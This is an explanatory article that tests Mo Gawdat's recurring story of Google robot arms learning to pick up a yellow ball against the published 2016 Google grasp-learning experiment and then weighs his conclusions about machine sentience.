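# Mo Gawdat's story of the Google robot arms and the yellow ball

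## The story and how Gawdat has told it

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian-born engineer and business executive who now writes and speaks about happiness and artificial intelligence (AI). In several interviews, he has said his fear of AI began at Google, when a robot arm that had failed for weeks to pick anything up lifted a yellow ball. Within days, he said, all the arms beside it could do the same. The details vary between tellings, and news sites changed them further.

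Gawdat worked for IBM, NCR and Microsoft before he joined Google in 2007. He first ran its business in emerging markets, where his task was to bring Google to what the company called the next four billion people. In 2013 he became chief business officer of Google X, and he left in 2018. Google X, now called X, is Google's laboratory for ambitious inventions that may well fail. X's *The Moonshot Podcast* presents it as "Google's Moonshot Factory", and Gawdat's website lists among its projects self-driving cars and Project Loon, a plan to beam internet access down from balloons. His own work there was commercial. He had written code for most of his life, but he does not describe himself building or training the arms in any of his tellings of the story.

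A gripper is the two-fingered hand at the end of a robot arm, though Gawdat uses the word for the whole arm. An arm farm is a group of robot arms that practise the same task side by side and pool their data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers tuned to fit examples, rather than from hand-written rules.

### The story in full

Gawdat gave his longest account of the story in June 2023, on Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary of a CEO, in the episode *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* He begins with the robots in car factories, which he says are precise but not intelligent, although people think they are, and cannot pick up the sheet metal if it moves by a micron. Computer scientists had long wanted to know how to program a machine to cope with such movement, and Google X's approach was to let the machine learn.

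The laboratory set up a farm of arms and put a basket of children's toys in front of them. An arm would reach down, try to grip something, fail, and show itself to a camera, so that the system had a record that this movement had not worked on that texture and material. Then it would try again. The farm was on the second floor and Gawdat's office was on the third. He sometimes walked past the farm and thought it would not work.

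After lunch one Friday, Gawdat saw an arm come down, pick up a soft yellow ball and show it to the camera. He was unimpressed, and went up to the third floor joking that they had spent all those millions of dollars on a yellow ball. He calls that first success a coincidence, the sort of thing that happens once in a million tries. Then, he says, "Monday morning, every one of them is picking every yellow ball."

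The speed struck Gawdat, as did the fact that nobody had told the arms how to do it, which he takes as a sign of sentience. When Bartlett later suggests that he must have celebrated, Gawdat corrects him, saying it was the moment of realisation and "This is when I decided to leave."

The circulating text of this interview is a third party's transcript and contains errors. It reads "locked as a yellow ball" where Gawdat almost certainly said "logged". The error obscures a detail of this version, in which an arm held its gripper up to the camera after failures as well as successes because that was how the system kept its records.

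X had a lab like the one in the story. Its website described "a one-of-a-kind lab of manipulation arms" built for machine learning research, where X's engineers worked with the research group Google Brain on robots that learn from shared experience. Gawdat does not name the experiment, the engineers or any publication in these interviews. Google published results from a farm of grasping arms in 2016, and that work is the obvious candidate, but the match is an inference.

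His account of why he left is harder to reconcile with the dates. One of his interviewers dated the ball to 2016. If that is right, he stayed for well over a year after deciding to leave. *Google exec ditches Moonshot labs for hippy life* (Davies, 2018) reported the departure in March 2018 and connected it with One Billion Happy, an organisation Gawdat had started to make a billion people happier. His son Ali had died after a botched operation in about 2014, and Gawdat published a book on happiness in his memory in 2017. He may have had both reasons for leaving and taken a long time to act on them, but the interviews in which he gives the robot arms as a reason come years after he left.

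### How the tellings differ

Gawdat told the story in 2021, two years before the Bartlett interview, when the journalist Hugo Rifkind interviewed him for *The Times* of London. The *New Zealand Herald* reprinted the piece. He told it again on a webcast by the American property-finance company Walker & Dunlop. The company's transcript is undated, but Gawdat says in it that 2029 is seven years away, which puts the webcast in 2022. The trade magazine AI Magazine published another version in August 2023.

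| Telling | How long the skill took to spread | What the arms could then do | How Gawdat reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifkind, 2021 | The next day | Pick up the ball; two days later, anything at all | It "completely froze me"; he saw the arms as very fast children |
| Walker & Dunlop, about 2022 | "Suddenly" | Grip the yellow ball, then "very quickly" every ball and every toy | Shock; he remembered his child learning to grip at six months |
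| The Diary of a CEO, June 2023 | Friday to Monday | Pick up every yellow ball | He joked about it, then decided to leave |
| AI Magazine, August 2023 | The next day | Pick up "the objects" | He thought it a fluke, then was stunned; he remembered his son's first puzzle piece |

Gawdat tells the same basic story across two years. The arms repeatedly fail to pick up toys, one arm picks up a yellow ball, and then all the arms succeed. The timing varies between a weekend and overnight. The weekend version runs from Friday lunch to Monday morning, nearly three days, which could have given the arms time for several times as many attempts as a single night.

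The "next day" timing may not come from Gawdat. In the *Times* piece it appears in Rifkind's narration, and in AI Magazine it is also the writer's paraphrase. The magazine prints a quotation about change coming in "2025, 2026" that almost exactly matches what Gawdat told Bartlett two months earlier, so its writer probably worked at least partly from the podcast and may have shortened the weekend to "the next day". Gawdat does not say "the next day" in the webcast or the podcast, the two versions that survive as continuous speech. I would give those two more weight than the others on details.

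The versions also differ on what the arms had learned. In 2021 Gawdat said they could pick up anything, which is close to a general solution to grasping. In 2023 he said they could pick up every yellow ball, which is a narrow skill, so the claim did not simply become broader over time. On the webcast he describes both stages, the ball first and the other toys soon after, and he may have just ended the story earlier when he talked to Bartlett.

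Smaller details also vary between tellings. Gawdat passes the arms every day in the *Times* version and every now and then in the podcast. The child he compares them with also changes. He told Rifkind that the arms were doing what takes children two years, while on the webcast he thought of his own child, who kept failing to grip things at six months and then managed it. In AI Magazine, he remembers his son Ali putting a first puzzle piece in its place. A child with a shape puzzle is also Gawdat's stock illustration of machine learning. He uses it with Bartlett, well after the ball story and separately from it, and on the webcast he uses it to explain a different Google project. Gawdat or the magazine may have conflated the illustration with the memory.

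In both the *Times* interview and the webcast, Gawdat describes two other episodes that had delighted him before he gets to the robot arms and the ball, where the mood changes. In the first, Google researchers ran a program on YouTube videos and it learned, without instruction, to pick out cats. Gawdat told Rifkind that he "freaking loved" the cats. In the second, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind showed Google's executives a system that had taught itself to play Atari games.

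### The books

The 2021 and 2022 interviews were both about *Scary Smart*, which came out in English in 2021. In the introduction to the German edition, Gawdat (2022) explains how machines learn, again using the example of a child working on a shape puzzle by trial and error while adults cheer. He doesn't mention the robot arms there. They seem more likely to appear in chapter 6, whose German title means "And then they learned", but the publisher's free excerpt ends at the start of chapter 1.

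The best sign that the book mentions the ball is a remark by Willy Walker, the host of the webcast. While discussing the book's argument with Gawdat, Walker spoke of "2016 when you saw the yellow ball" before Gawdat had brought it up. Gawdat did not correct the year.

Gawdat has since written another book, *Alive*, which Bartlett called something of a follow-on to *Scary Smart* in The Diary of a CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). The notes to *Tech Whistleblower*, a June 2026 episode of the same podcast, announced the book for October 2026 but did not indicate whether it includes the story of the robot arms.

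### What the press did with it

The *Times* interview set off a round of short news items in 2021, and most people who know the story probably met it in one of these. The items quote one phrase differently. In the *New Zealand Herald* reprint, Gawdat says "we had those things for weeks", but in International Business Times he says "for a week". Israel365 News' *Fmr Google executive warns* (2021) also has "for a week". One site may have copied the other, or both may have followed an earlier text of the interview. Without the page as *The Times* first ran it, neither version can be called a misquotation. "Weeks" fits better with other accounts, since Rifkind writes of "week after week of fumbling" and Gawdat says on the webcast that the first success came a few weeks into the experiment. "A week" makes the learning look much faster than he claims elsewhere.

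The gesture to the camera changed more in the retellings. Rifkind wrote that the arm showed the ball "proudly", but the adverb is outside the quotation marks and is probably the interviewer's joke. Dan Robitzki's *Former Google Exec Warns That AI Researchers Are “Creating God”* turned this into an arm that held the ball up to the researchers and seemed, to Gawdat, to be showing off. Israel365 News has the same version, and Stealth Optional's *AI researchers are “creating God” says scared Ex-Google exec* has the arm showing the ball off to the camera. In Gawdat's account to Bartlett, the arms had been showing their failures to the same camera all along, so there is no reason to read the gesture as showing off.

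Robitzki also describes the arms as built to find and pick up a small ball. This leaves out the basket of mixed toys, which accounted for most of the difficulty. In the International Business Times version, a single arm picks up a ball and within days learns to pick up anything. That version omits the spread of the ability from one arm to all the others, which Gawdat found so striking.

Several of the items join remarks that are far apart in the interview. Robitzki puts "this is really scary" directly before "It completely froze me", which does little harm because Gawdat was talking about the arms both times. International Business Times puts "The reality is, we're creating God" directly after the "very, very fast children", which matters more because it makes "God" seem to refer to a set of arms picking up toys. In Rifkind's text, the God remark comes much later, after Gawdat has seen where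 the technology is heading. Gawdat later told the interview site Thought Economics that the line had upset a few people. He did not withdraw it, and explained that he meant a future superintelligence able to perform what he called godlike feats.

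## What Google's robot arms did in the 2016 experiment

On 8 March 2016, Google published a blog post about robot arms that had spent two months practising how to pick things up. Sergey Levine, a research scientist at Google, wrote the post and ran the experiment with Peter Pastor, Alex Krizhevsky and Deirdre Quillen. These were probably the arms in Gawdat's story.

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) sets out the technical details and lists Google rather than X as the employer of all four authors. In the blog post *Deep Learning for Robots* (2016), Levine thanked colleagues at Google Research and X for contributing expertise and time.

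Most robots of the period looked at a scene, built a model of it, planned a movement and then carried it out. Levine objected that this tends to fail in clutter, where the robot's model is always slightly wrong. A tennis player watches the ball and racket while serving and corrects the swing as it happens. The researchers wanted the arms to learn from practice how to correct their movements in a similar way.

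### The arms and the bins

Each arm had seven joints. Its gripper flexed slightly around oddly shaped objects, but the hold was loose and objects tended to slip out. A camera behind the arm pointed over it at a metal bin, whose sloping sides kept objects from getting stuck in the corners. The camera recorded depth as well as colour, but the learning system used only the colour images.

The bins held common household and office objects between 4 and 20 centimetres long. Children's toys and sponges were among them, according to Popular Science's *Google's Robots Are Learning How To Pick Things Up*. People turned the system on and swapped the objects from time to time, but otherwise left the arms alone. Nobody labelled images or showed the arms how to grasp.

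The arms started out with the same hardware, but their cameras sat at slightly different angles, the lighting varied, and the fingers wore down unevenly over the months. This variety helped because a system that has to work on all the arms cannot depend on the exact position of one camera or the exact shape of one gripper.

Between 6 and 14 arms worked at any one time. Together they made about 800,000 attempts to pick up an object in two months, an average of around 13,000 a day. Levine put the practice time at about 3,000 robot-hours, which works out to 13 or 14 seconds per attempt. Each arm would have practised for roughly four to eight hours a day, so the arms do not seem to have run around the clock for the full two months.

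This was a lot of practice by the standards of the time. A few months earlier, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta had reported in *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015) on a robot that learned from 50,000 attempts over 700 hours. *Robot Learning in Homes* (2018) calls Google's set-up an "Arm-Farm", and Gawdat later spoke of a farm too. According to the review *Grasp Learning* (2022), researchers train most grasping systems in simulation and only a few entirely on physical robots, as Google did.

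### One grasp attempt, step by step

At the start of each attempt, the camera photographs the bin before the gripper comes into view, so the objects are clearly visible. Once the gripper is over the bin, the camera takes another image, I, and the system chooses a movement, v. Five numbers describe each possible movement. Three give the distance to travel in each direction, and the other two are the sine and cosine of the angle by which the gripper should turn. The gripper always points straight down, so the system doesn't choose a tilt.

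The central part of the system is a neural network called the grasp predictor. It takes the two images and one possible movement and produces a score between 0 and 1, written g(I, v). The score estimates the probability that the arm will end up holding something if the gripper makes that movement and then closes. Any object in the bin counts, and the system does not identify the objects or choose one as a target.

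To find a good movement, the program uses a technique called the cross-entropy method. It draws 64 candidates at random from a bell curve centred on the gripper's current position, scores them, and keeps the best 6. It then fits a new bell curve to those 6 and draws the next 64 candidates from it. The program does three rounds, scoring 192 candidates in total, and each round concentrates the search on the more promising part of the bin. It rejects candidates that would take the gripper outside its workspace or turn it by more than 180 degrees.

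The program then has to decide whether to make the best movement, v*, or close the gripper where it is. It works out the score for staying still and closing, g(I, 0), and divides it by the score for the best movement:

r = g(I, 0) / g(I, v*)

If r is above 0.9, moving would gain very little, so the gripper closes. If r is 0.5 or less, the gripper is probably in a bad place, so the arm lifts it 4 to 10 centimetres above the table as it moves, to avoid hitting other objects. For values in between, the arm makes the best movement at table height. For example, if v* scores 0.80 and closing now scores 0.76, r is 0.95 and the gripper closes. If closing now scores 0.60, r is 0.75 and the gripper moves at table height. If closing now scores 0.20, r is 0.25 and the arm lifts the gripper as it moves.

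The program takes a new image, runs the search again and issues a new command two to five times a second, even if the arm hasn't finished its previous movement. This process, continuous servoing, repeatedly corrects the gripper's movement until the gripper closes. If an object rolls away or the arm is slightly off target, the next image shows the error and the next command can correct it.

So the arms learned one part of this procedure, the score. The researchers wrote the search and the rules for closing and raising the gripper, which they described as "somewhat ad-hoc". They also set the workspace limits by hand, moving the arm into each corner and recording its position, and assumed the table's height was known.

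### How the system learned

The system checked in two ways whether each attempt had worked. First, if the gripper's fingers had stopped more than a centimetre apart, something was probably between them. This test often missed thin objects, so the researchers added a drop test. The arm moved out of the camera's view, and the camera photographed the bin. The arm then dropped anything in the gripper back into the bin, and the camera took a second picture. If the two pictures differed, the arm had picked something up.

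That result became the attempt's label, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An attempt with ten steps produced ten training examples, all with the same label. Each example paired the image from one step with the movement from the gripper's position at that step to the place where it finally closed. The network could therefore learn from failures as well as successes.

Training adjusted the numbers inside the network to reduce a penalty. If g is the network's score for a movement, the penalty was −log g for an example from a successful attempt and −log(1 − g) for one from a failure. Confident mistakes received the largest penalties. For a movement that fails, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 2.3, while a score of 0.6 gives about 0.9.

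The method treats several small movements as equivalent to one direct movement between the same two points. This simplification is wrong if the gripper pushes an object along the way. Levine and colleagues acknowledged this but found that the approximation worked well in practice. They left deliberate pushing and repositioning to future work, although Levine described the arms sometimes isolating one object from a group before grasping it.

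The arms collected their first training data by attempting grasps with randomly chosen movements. These attempts succeeded 10 to 30% of the time, depending on what was in the bin, so early successes were common across the group.

About half of the data came from random grasps. For the rest, the arms used the latest version of the grasp predictor. To update it, the researchers retrained it on all the data collected so far and installed the new version on every arm. At first the gripper made one movement and closed, but by the end of the experiment each attempt had ten steps.

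When an arm grasped an object, the attempt went into the shared data as one more example. The success did not change how that arm or the others behaved until the next network update. All the arms could then improve together because they used the same network.

The blog post and the paper differ on how often the team updated the network on the robots. In the blog post, Levine wrote that the team trained the network on the latest data each day and put the result on the robots the following day. In the paper, Levine and colleagues reported four updates over the whole course of data collection. The paper is probably the better guide because it gives a specific count, and because daily updates from the start would have ended random grasping almost at once unless the researchers chose to continue it. Neither document explains the difference, but the team may have retrained the network every day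 for part of the experiment and counted only the main versions in the paper.

The success rate during practice rose from 10–20% at the start to around 70% at the end. The final figure slightly understates the predictor's ability, because the program still made one decision in ten at random to keep the arms trying new things.

### Results on unfamiliar objects

The researchers tested whether the arms could pick up objects that had not appeared in training, including staplers, tape dispensers, sticky notes, and soft or translucent items. In the main test, an arm had to remove objects from a full bin without putting any back, so it could not keep picking up the easy ones. The researchers ran this test four times, with 30 attempts each. In a second test, the arm made 100 attempts and returned each object to the bin.

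The researchers compared the system with three alternatives. One used the same network design and training data but chose a grasp from a single image and carried it out without correction. Another, designed by hand, used depth images to divide the scene into objects and line up the fingers with each one. The third grasped at random. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed.

| Method | First 10 attempts | First 20 | First 30 | 100 attempts, objects returned |
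|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp predictor with continuous servoing | 10.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Learned grasp without continuous correction | 27.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% | 43% |
| Hand-designed system | 32.5% | 35.0% | 50.8% | 35% |
| Random grasping | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 69% |

Continuous servoing roughly halved the failure rate over the first 30 attempts, from 33.7% to 17.5%. This is the most informative comparison in the results table, because both systems learned from the same data. The hand-designed system's result is harder to interpret because its camera was about a metre from the table, too far away to make out small, flat objects. Levine and colleagues noted that many practical systems avoid this problem with a camera on the wrist, so a better-equipped version might have done much better.

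The tests were small, so chance alone could shift the 17.5% failure rate (21 failures in 120 attempts) by about seven percentage points either way. But the gap between the full system and random grasping is far too large to be due to chance. The arm emptied the bin within 30 attempts in one of the four runs and had one object left in each of the other three.

The researchers also trained separate predictors on roughly the first eighth, quarter and half of the data to estimate how good the system would have been at earlier stages.

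| Share of the data | Training images | Failures in first 10 attempts | Failures in first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 182,249 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 25% | 407,729 | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 900,162 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 2,898,410 | 10.0% | 17.5% |

An eighth of the data is about 100,000 attempts, and a predictor trained on that many still failed almost half the time. Performance kept improving as the data grew. The first half of the data averages a little over two images per attempt, which fits the short attempts of the random phase. If most of that half did come from random grasping, the system learned a great deal from movements that weren't aimed at anything. The second half contained more than twice as many images as the first because attempts had become longer, so the last step in the table doubles the number of attempts but more than triples the number of images.

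These predictors show how performance depended on the amount of data, but not how the arms changed from day to day. Neither the paper nor the blog post gives daily success rates.

The arms also developed different grips for different materials. They picked up hard objects with a finger on either side, but with sponges and paper tissues they often pushed one finger into the middle and pinched. The researchers had not programmed this second grip and counted such discoveries among the most exciting aspects of the method. The training procedure is enough to explain it. Pinching the middle of a sponge works, so those attempts would have been labeled as successes, and the predictor learned to score similar movements highly.

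### What the arms could not do, and what came next

Levine and colleagues said the skill had limits. All the practice had taken place on flat surfaces, so they did not expect the method to work well on shelves or in narrow spaces. The method worked despite small differences between grippers, but they did not expect it to transfer readily to a very different robot. Every arm had also worked in the same controlled laboratory.

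Hans Peter Brøndmo, who led X's robotics project, later recalled a small group of industrial robots that learned to pick up toys, keys and household items in 2016. In *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab* (2021), he wrote that it took the equivalent of four months for one robot to learn a simple grasp with a 75% success rate. He did not name the paper, but four months roughly matches its 3,000 robot-hours, which equal 125 days of non-stop work by a single arm. His success rate is a little below the 80 to 82.5% in the published tests, and he did not explain how he arrived at it.

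The researchers soon tested whether the data could help a different kind of robot. In a later version of the paper, Levine, Pastor Sampedro and colleagues (2017) described a second experiment in which 8 robots of another type made more than 900,000 grasp attempts. They found that combining data from different robots could make grasping more reliable, which extended shared practice beyond a group of nearly identical arms.

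In 2018, Google and X researchers, including Levine and Pastor, tested the original method again to compare it with a newer one. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the newer method succeeded in 96% of attempts on unfamiliar objects. The original succeeded in 78% after training on 900,000 grasps, probably those from the second experiment, and in 67% after training on 400,000 grasps from the newer project. The objects and robots differed from those in the 2016 tests, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they also suggest that the method worked most of the time and still failed often.

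Google released data from the first experiment in August 2016. Its *Grasping Dataset* download page describes roughly 650,000 attempts and 886 gigabytes of files, but the files are no longer available there. Unless a copy survives elsewhere, outside researchers cannot use the recordings to work out when the arms improved.

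## Where the story and the published record agree and differ

The experiment Google published in March 2016 is probably the one in Gawdat's story, but nobody who worked on it seems to have said so in public. Brøndmo wrote about the 2016 arms in the same year that *The Times* interviewed Gawdat, but mentioned neither Gawdat nor a ball. The link is therefore based on similarities in place, date and method.

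### Which experiment Gawdat saw

Wired, which visited X in 2019, reported that X's engineers had collaborated on the project and hosted the hardware, so Gawdat could have seen the arms even though Levine and his co-authors worked for Google rather than X. Gawdat puts the arms on the second floor, below his office on the third. In Wired's *Inside Google’s 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body* (2024), Brøndmo describes the X building as a three-storey converted department store. During Wired's 2019 visit, a newer group of robots was sorting rubbish on the second floor. Gawdat's layout is therefore possible, though the 2016 arms may have stood elsewhere.

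The dates also fit, but narrowly. According to *Inside Robotics at X* (Brøndmo, 2017), the robotics companies that Google had bought joined X in late 2015. Google announced its results on 8 March 2016, after the arms had practised for two months. If Willy Walker was right to date the yellow ball to 2016, and the ball belongs to this experiment, Gawdat saw it in the first ten weeks of that year. A later date would suggest that he saw the researchers' second run, which used the same method with eight arms of a different type.

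The difference in how the camera was used is harder to explain. In Gawdat's fullest account, each arm shows its gripper to a camera after an attempt. The 2016 arms instead moved out of view so that the camera could photograph the bin.

Google's researchers did add such a gesture later. Their 2016 system recorded only whether an arm had picked something up. Jang, Vijayanarasimhan and colleagues wanted arms to pick up a particular kind of object on request, so they also needed a record of what each arm had grasped (*End-to-End Learning of Semantic Grasping*, 2017). They programmed eight arms to lift grasped objects close to the camera. Paid online workers labelled 20,000 of the resulting pictures by type of object, and a neural network trained on those labels classified another 300,000. These labels would explain Gawdat's remark that the system logged the object as a yellow ball.

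The gesture appears again in *Grasp2Vec* (Jang, Devin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used six or seven arms, each with its own bin of six objects drawn from a set of about 500. For each successful grasp, the system kept pictures of the bin before and after, and of the object held up to the camera. A neural network turned each picture into a list of numbers. Training adjusted the network until the numbers for the bin before the grasp, minus those for the bin after it, came close to the numbers for the object. The system thus learned to recognise objects without human labels. The paper appeared in November 2018, eight months after the press reported that Gawdat was leaving, although the researchers may have collected some of the data earlier.

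Neither experiment fits the rest of the story, because both relied on arms that could already grasp. The general grasping system in the 2017 work picked up something on about 73% of attempts, and *Grasp2Vec* used 437,000 successful real-world grasps. Gawdat would not have watched those arms fail for weeks. The gesture isn't an exact match either, since he says the arms also showed the camera their failures.

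Gawdat may have combined two memories, one of arms struggling in early 2016 and one of arms holding objects up to a camera a year or so later. Brøndmo described a lab of robot arms at X as late as October 2017, when Gawdat still worked there. Gawdat could also have seen an unpublished trial. The 2016 experiment is still the best candidate, because its arms started without any skill and improved together.

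### How the claims compare

If the 2016 experiment is the right one, some of Gawdat's claims match the published accounts and others do not.

| Gawdat's claim | Published accounts | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Many arms practised side by side | 6 to 14 arms pooled their attempts | Yes |
| The objects were children's toys | Toys were among the household and office objects | Yes, in part |
| One was a soft yellow ball | No full list of objects | Unknown |
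| Nobody told the arms how to pick it up | The arms learned which movements work; people wrote the search and the rules for closing | Mostly |
| The arms failed for weeks before one succeeded | 10–30% of random attempts succeeded | No |
| One success taught the other arms | Each attempt was one of about 800,000 | No |
| All the arms improved at once | Every arm received the same new network | Yes, after a network update |
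| The arms mastered the skill in days | Improvement continued for two months | No |
| The arms could pick up anything | 17.5–20% of attempts on unfamiliar objects failed | No |

The toys are the easiest part of the story to confirm, since Wired also listed plush toys among the objects, along with pens and paint brushes. A soft ball would have been an ordinary object in one of the bins.

### The weeks of failure

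Each arm attempted a grasp about every 13.5 seconds, or about 267 times an hour. Random grasping succeeded at least 10% of the time, so an arm would have made about 27 or more successful grasps an hour. On average, the first would have come by the tenth attempt, within a little over two minutes.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that one arm fails all 267 attempts in an hour is 0.9^267, or less than one in a trillion. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an awkward set of objects can make a whole session harder, but this cannot lengthen the wait for a success from two minutes to several weeks.

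*Google Might Be the First to Put Real AI in a Robot Body* (Allinson, 2024) gives a lower starting success rate for Google's arms, about 7%. At 13.5 seconds per attempt, the average wait for a success would then be just over three minutes. But 13.5 seconds is an average for the whole experiment, and early attempts were probably quicker because the gripper made only one movement before it closed.

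On The Diary of a CEO, Gawdat described the arms succeeding once in a million tries. At that rate, they would probably have succeeded once or not at all in the entire experiment. The published success rate implies at least 40,000 successes in the random half of the data alone.

There may still have been an earlier period of failure that the researchers did not report. Levine and colleagues give the length of data collection as two months in some places and "several months" in others. Engineers also often spend time getting new equipment to work before they record results, and an arm with a badly set gripper or a programming fault could easily fail for weeks. Such a period would support Gawdat's claim, but there is no direct evidence for it.

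### How a skill reached every arm

If an arm did pick up a yellow ball one Friday during the random phase, that attempt would have added two images to the data. Even the predictor trained on only the first eighth of the data used more than 182,000 images, so those two would have made up about one part in 90,000. Removing them would have made no visible difference to what the arms could do on Monday.

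All the arms were choosing movements at random, so the one that picked up the ball was lucky rather than more skilled than the others. The network also learned from the failures, which far outnumbered the successes early in the experiment.

Google's announcement may have encouraged the idea that one arm could teach the rest. Levine wrote that "networked robots can instantaneously share their experience with one another". He was referring to the recorded attempts, which the system could pool immediately, but the arms gained no skill from them until the network was updated. Robohub's *Stifled ambitions* later described a room of arms that learned to grasp objects and taught the other robots to do the same, which a reader could easily take to mean that one arm learned the skill and passed it on.

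Gawdat's memory of all the arms improving together is much more plausible. Someone who saw the arms before and after a network update would have seen the whole group get better. The blog post describes daily updates, so one between Friday and Monday would have been routine. The paper reports four updates, about one every two weeks, in which case Gawdat would have needed some luck with the timing. By 2019, X was upgrading its rubbish-sorting robots every week or two, after quality checks.

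### Days or months

At the experiment's average pace, the arms would have made about 37,000 attempts between Friday lunch and Monday morning, less than 5% of the total. Fourteen arms working nonstop could have made around 250,000, but they seem to have worked far less than that on most days.

An eighth of the data is about a week of practice at the average pace. The predictor trained on it did much better than random grasping but still failed almost half the time.

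Gawdat was right that the arms learned faster than a child. Levine made a similar comparison in 2016, writing that children can grasp reliably after one year and take around four years to develop more precise grips. He attributed the arms' speed to their number, since fourteen robots practising in parallel gain experience much faster than one.

### What the arms could pick up

Rifkind wrote that within three days of the first ball the arms could pick up "anything at all". At the end of the 2016 experiment, they still failed on about one attempt in five or six. The general grasping system that Jang and colleagues tested in 2017 drew on about 2 million grasps and failed on roughly one attempt in four, though with different arms and objects. When Wired visited X in 2019, one of the newer robots reached for a bowl and missed it.

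The claim is closer to the truth if the arm is allowed more than one try. In the bin-emptying tests, an arm never had more than one object left after 30 attempts. In two of the three runs where one remained, it picked up that object on the next attempt. Someone who watched for several minutes without counting failures might well conclude that the arm could eventually pick up whatever was in front of it.

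Gawdat's narrower claim, that by Monday the arms were "picking every yellow ball", does not match how the 2016 system worked. An arm could pick up a yellow ball, but only because the ball offered a promising grip. The system did not choose a target, so it could not look for balls or for anything yellow. When Jang and colleagues asked their general grasping system for a particular kind of object from a bin of five, about one in five of its successful grasps picked up the right kind, which is no better than chance.

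Allinson describes a Google robot arm that followed an instruction to take a yellow Lego brick from a tray and nudged other bricks out of the way to reach it. The arms were already skilled by then, so this was not the first success that Gawdat remembers. The resemblance to his yellow ball is probably a coincidence, since bright plastic toys are common in robot laboratories.

### A version that could be true

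Gawdat walked past the arms and did not count their attempts, so they could have seemed to him to be failing for weeks even though they were succeeding regularly.

If he stopped to watch one arm for about half a minute each time, he would have seen two attempts per visit. At a 10% success rate, he would have had a 28% chance of seeing no success in six visits, and about a 4% chance if he stopped every working day for three weeks. His account to Bartlett, in which he passed the arms "every now and then", is therefore easier to believe than the *Times* version, in which he passed them every day. Successes were also easy to miss, because the arm dropped whatever it lifted back into the bin and started again.

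The improvement may also have looked sudden. Levine and colleagues found that it took until at least halfway through data collection for the system to reach a high success rate and outperform the two non-random alternatives they tested. That was about a month into the experiment, and much of the random grasping probably came before then.

If the researchers had used only random grasping for the first month and then installed a predictor over a weekend, the bin-emptying tests suggest that every arm could have gone from picking something up in about one of four tries on Friday to three of four on Monday. That is about the largest jump consistent with the figures. There were four updates spread over the experiment, so the real improvement probably came in smaller steps.

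In this version, the first grasp was a random one that happened to succeed, so Gawdat was right to tell The Diary of a CEO that it was "a coincidence" and "not science at all". His mistake would be to connect the ball to what he saw on Monday, because the arms would have improved after the network update whether or not he had seen one pick up a ball.

Gawdat told the story to Rifkind about five years after the experiment and to Bartlett about seven years after it. By then, weeks of mostly failed attempts, one memorable success and a later improvement could easily have merged in his memory into a single weekend. Ordinary errors of memory are enough to explain the differences, so there is no need to suppose that he made the story up.

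## Do Gawdat's conclusions about AI follow?

Gawdat's conclusions about AI could be right even if his account of the weekend is wrong. He takes the arms as evidence that machines are sentient, that people must raise them like children, and that they will soon surpass us. He also says the arms are why he left Google. If he saw the 2016 arms, how they worked is a fair test of these conclusions.

### Working it out alone

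On The Diary of a CEO, Gawdat said he had realised there was "a sentience" to the arms, because nobody had told them how to pick up the ball. Nobody wrote a rule for gripping balls, but the engineers supplied the goal, the success tests, the permitted movements and the rule for closing the gripper. The arms learned which movements tend to work, including a different grip for soft objects. Levine and colleagues also pointed out that an operator could easily make the arm grasp in a particular place by restricting the movements the program considered.

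Plenty of ordinary software learns in this way. A spam filter learns from labelled messages which words are signs of junk, without anyone listing them. If learning without instruction were enough for sentience, the spam filter would be sentient too. Gawdat's argument therefore also depends on his definition of sentience.

Philosophers usually use "sentience" to mean the capacity for felt experience, such as pain. Gawdat defined it to Bartlett as engaging in life with free will and an awareness of one's surroundings and place in life, with a beginning and an end. These are different things, since a newborn baby can feel pain but do little about it, and a machine might act very independently and feel nothing.

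The arms fit even Gawdat's definition poorly. They come closest on awareness, since the network had to find the gripper in the camera image and estimate its position relative to the objects. But the grasp predictor kept no memory of earlier attempts beyond what training had built into it. Given the same two images and the same movement, it would produce the same score every time. The arm's "free will" amounted to making the best-scoring movement the search found, with some decisions made at random during practice.

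Gawdat extends the argument to emotions. He defines fear as the judgement that a future moment is less safe than the present one. A machine that foresaw a tidal wave heading for its data centre might copy its code elsewhere, and he would call that fear, just as he would call it fear when a pufferfish puffs itself up. He acknowledged that the machines of 2023 could not do this. But a flood-warning program already compares future safety with present safety. Either the program is afraid, or his definition leaves out the feeling of fear, which is the point in dispute.

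Gawdat's best reply, which he gave to Rifkind, is that nobody can measure love in another person, so we judge it by its effects and should judge machines the same way. This has some force against anyone who demands proof of a machine's inner life, since nobody can prove another person's either. But we attribute feelings to other people because they have brains like ours and they flinch and complain when something hurts, not because of their skills. When Rifkind asked about pleasure and play, Gawdat answered with examples of skill, saying that AI was the world champion at Atari games and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*.

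Some philosophers think that the right computation would produce experience in any material, so a neural network could in principle be sentient. They would still need a reason to think that estimating the chance of a successful grasp is the right computation. Gawdat, however, told Rifkind that even a pebble is conscious, because it is "conscious of gravity". By that standard, the arms were already conscious during their weeks of failure, and picking up the ball did not change that.

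### Very fast children

Gawdat's figure of two years for a child to learn to grasp is reasonable, since it falls between the ages Levine gave for reliable and precise grips. But his comparison makes the arms seem to learn faster than they did, because it counts calendar time and ignores how many arms there were. Together they practised for about 3,000 hours. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day has about 3,650 waking hours in its first year and spends many of them learning other things, so the arms probably learned more slowly per hour of practice.

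Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said in 2026 that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

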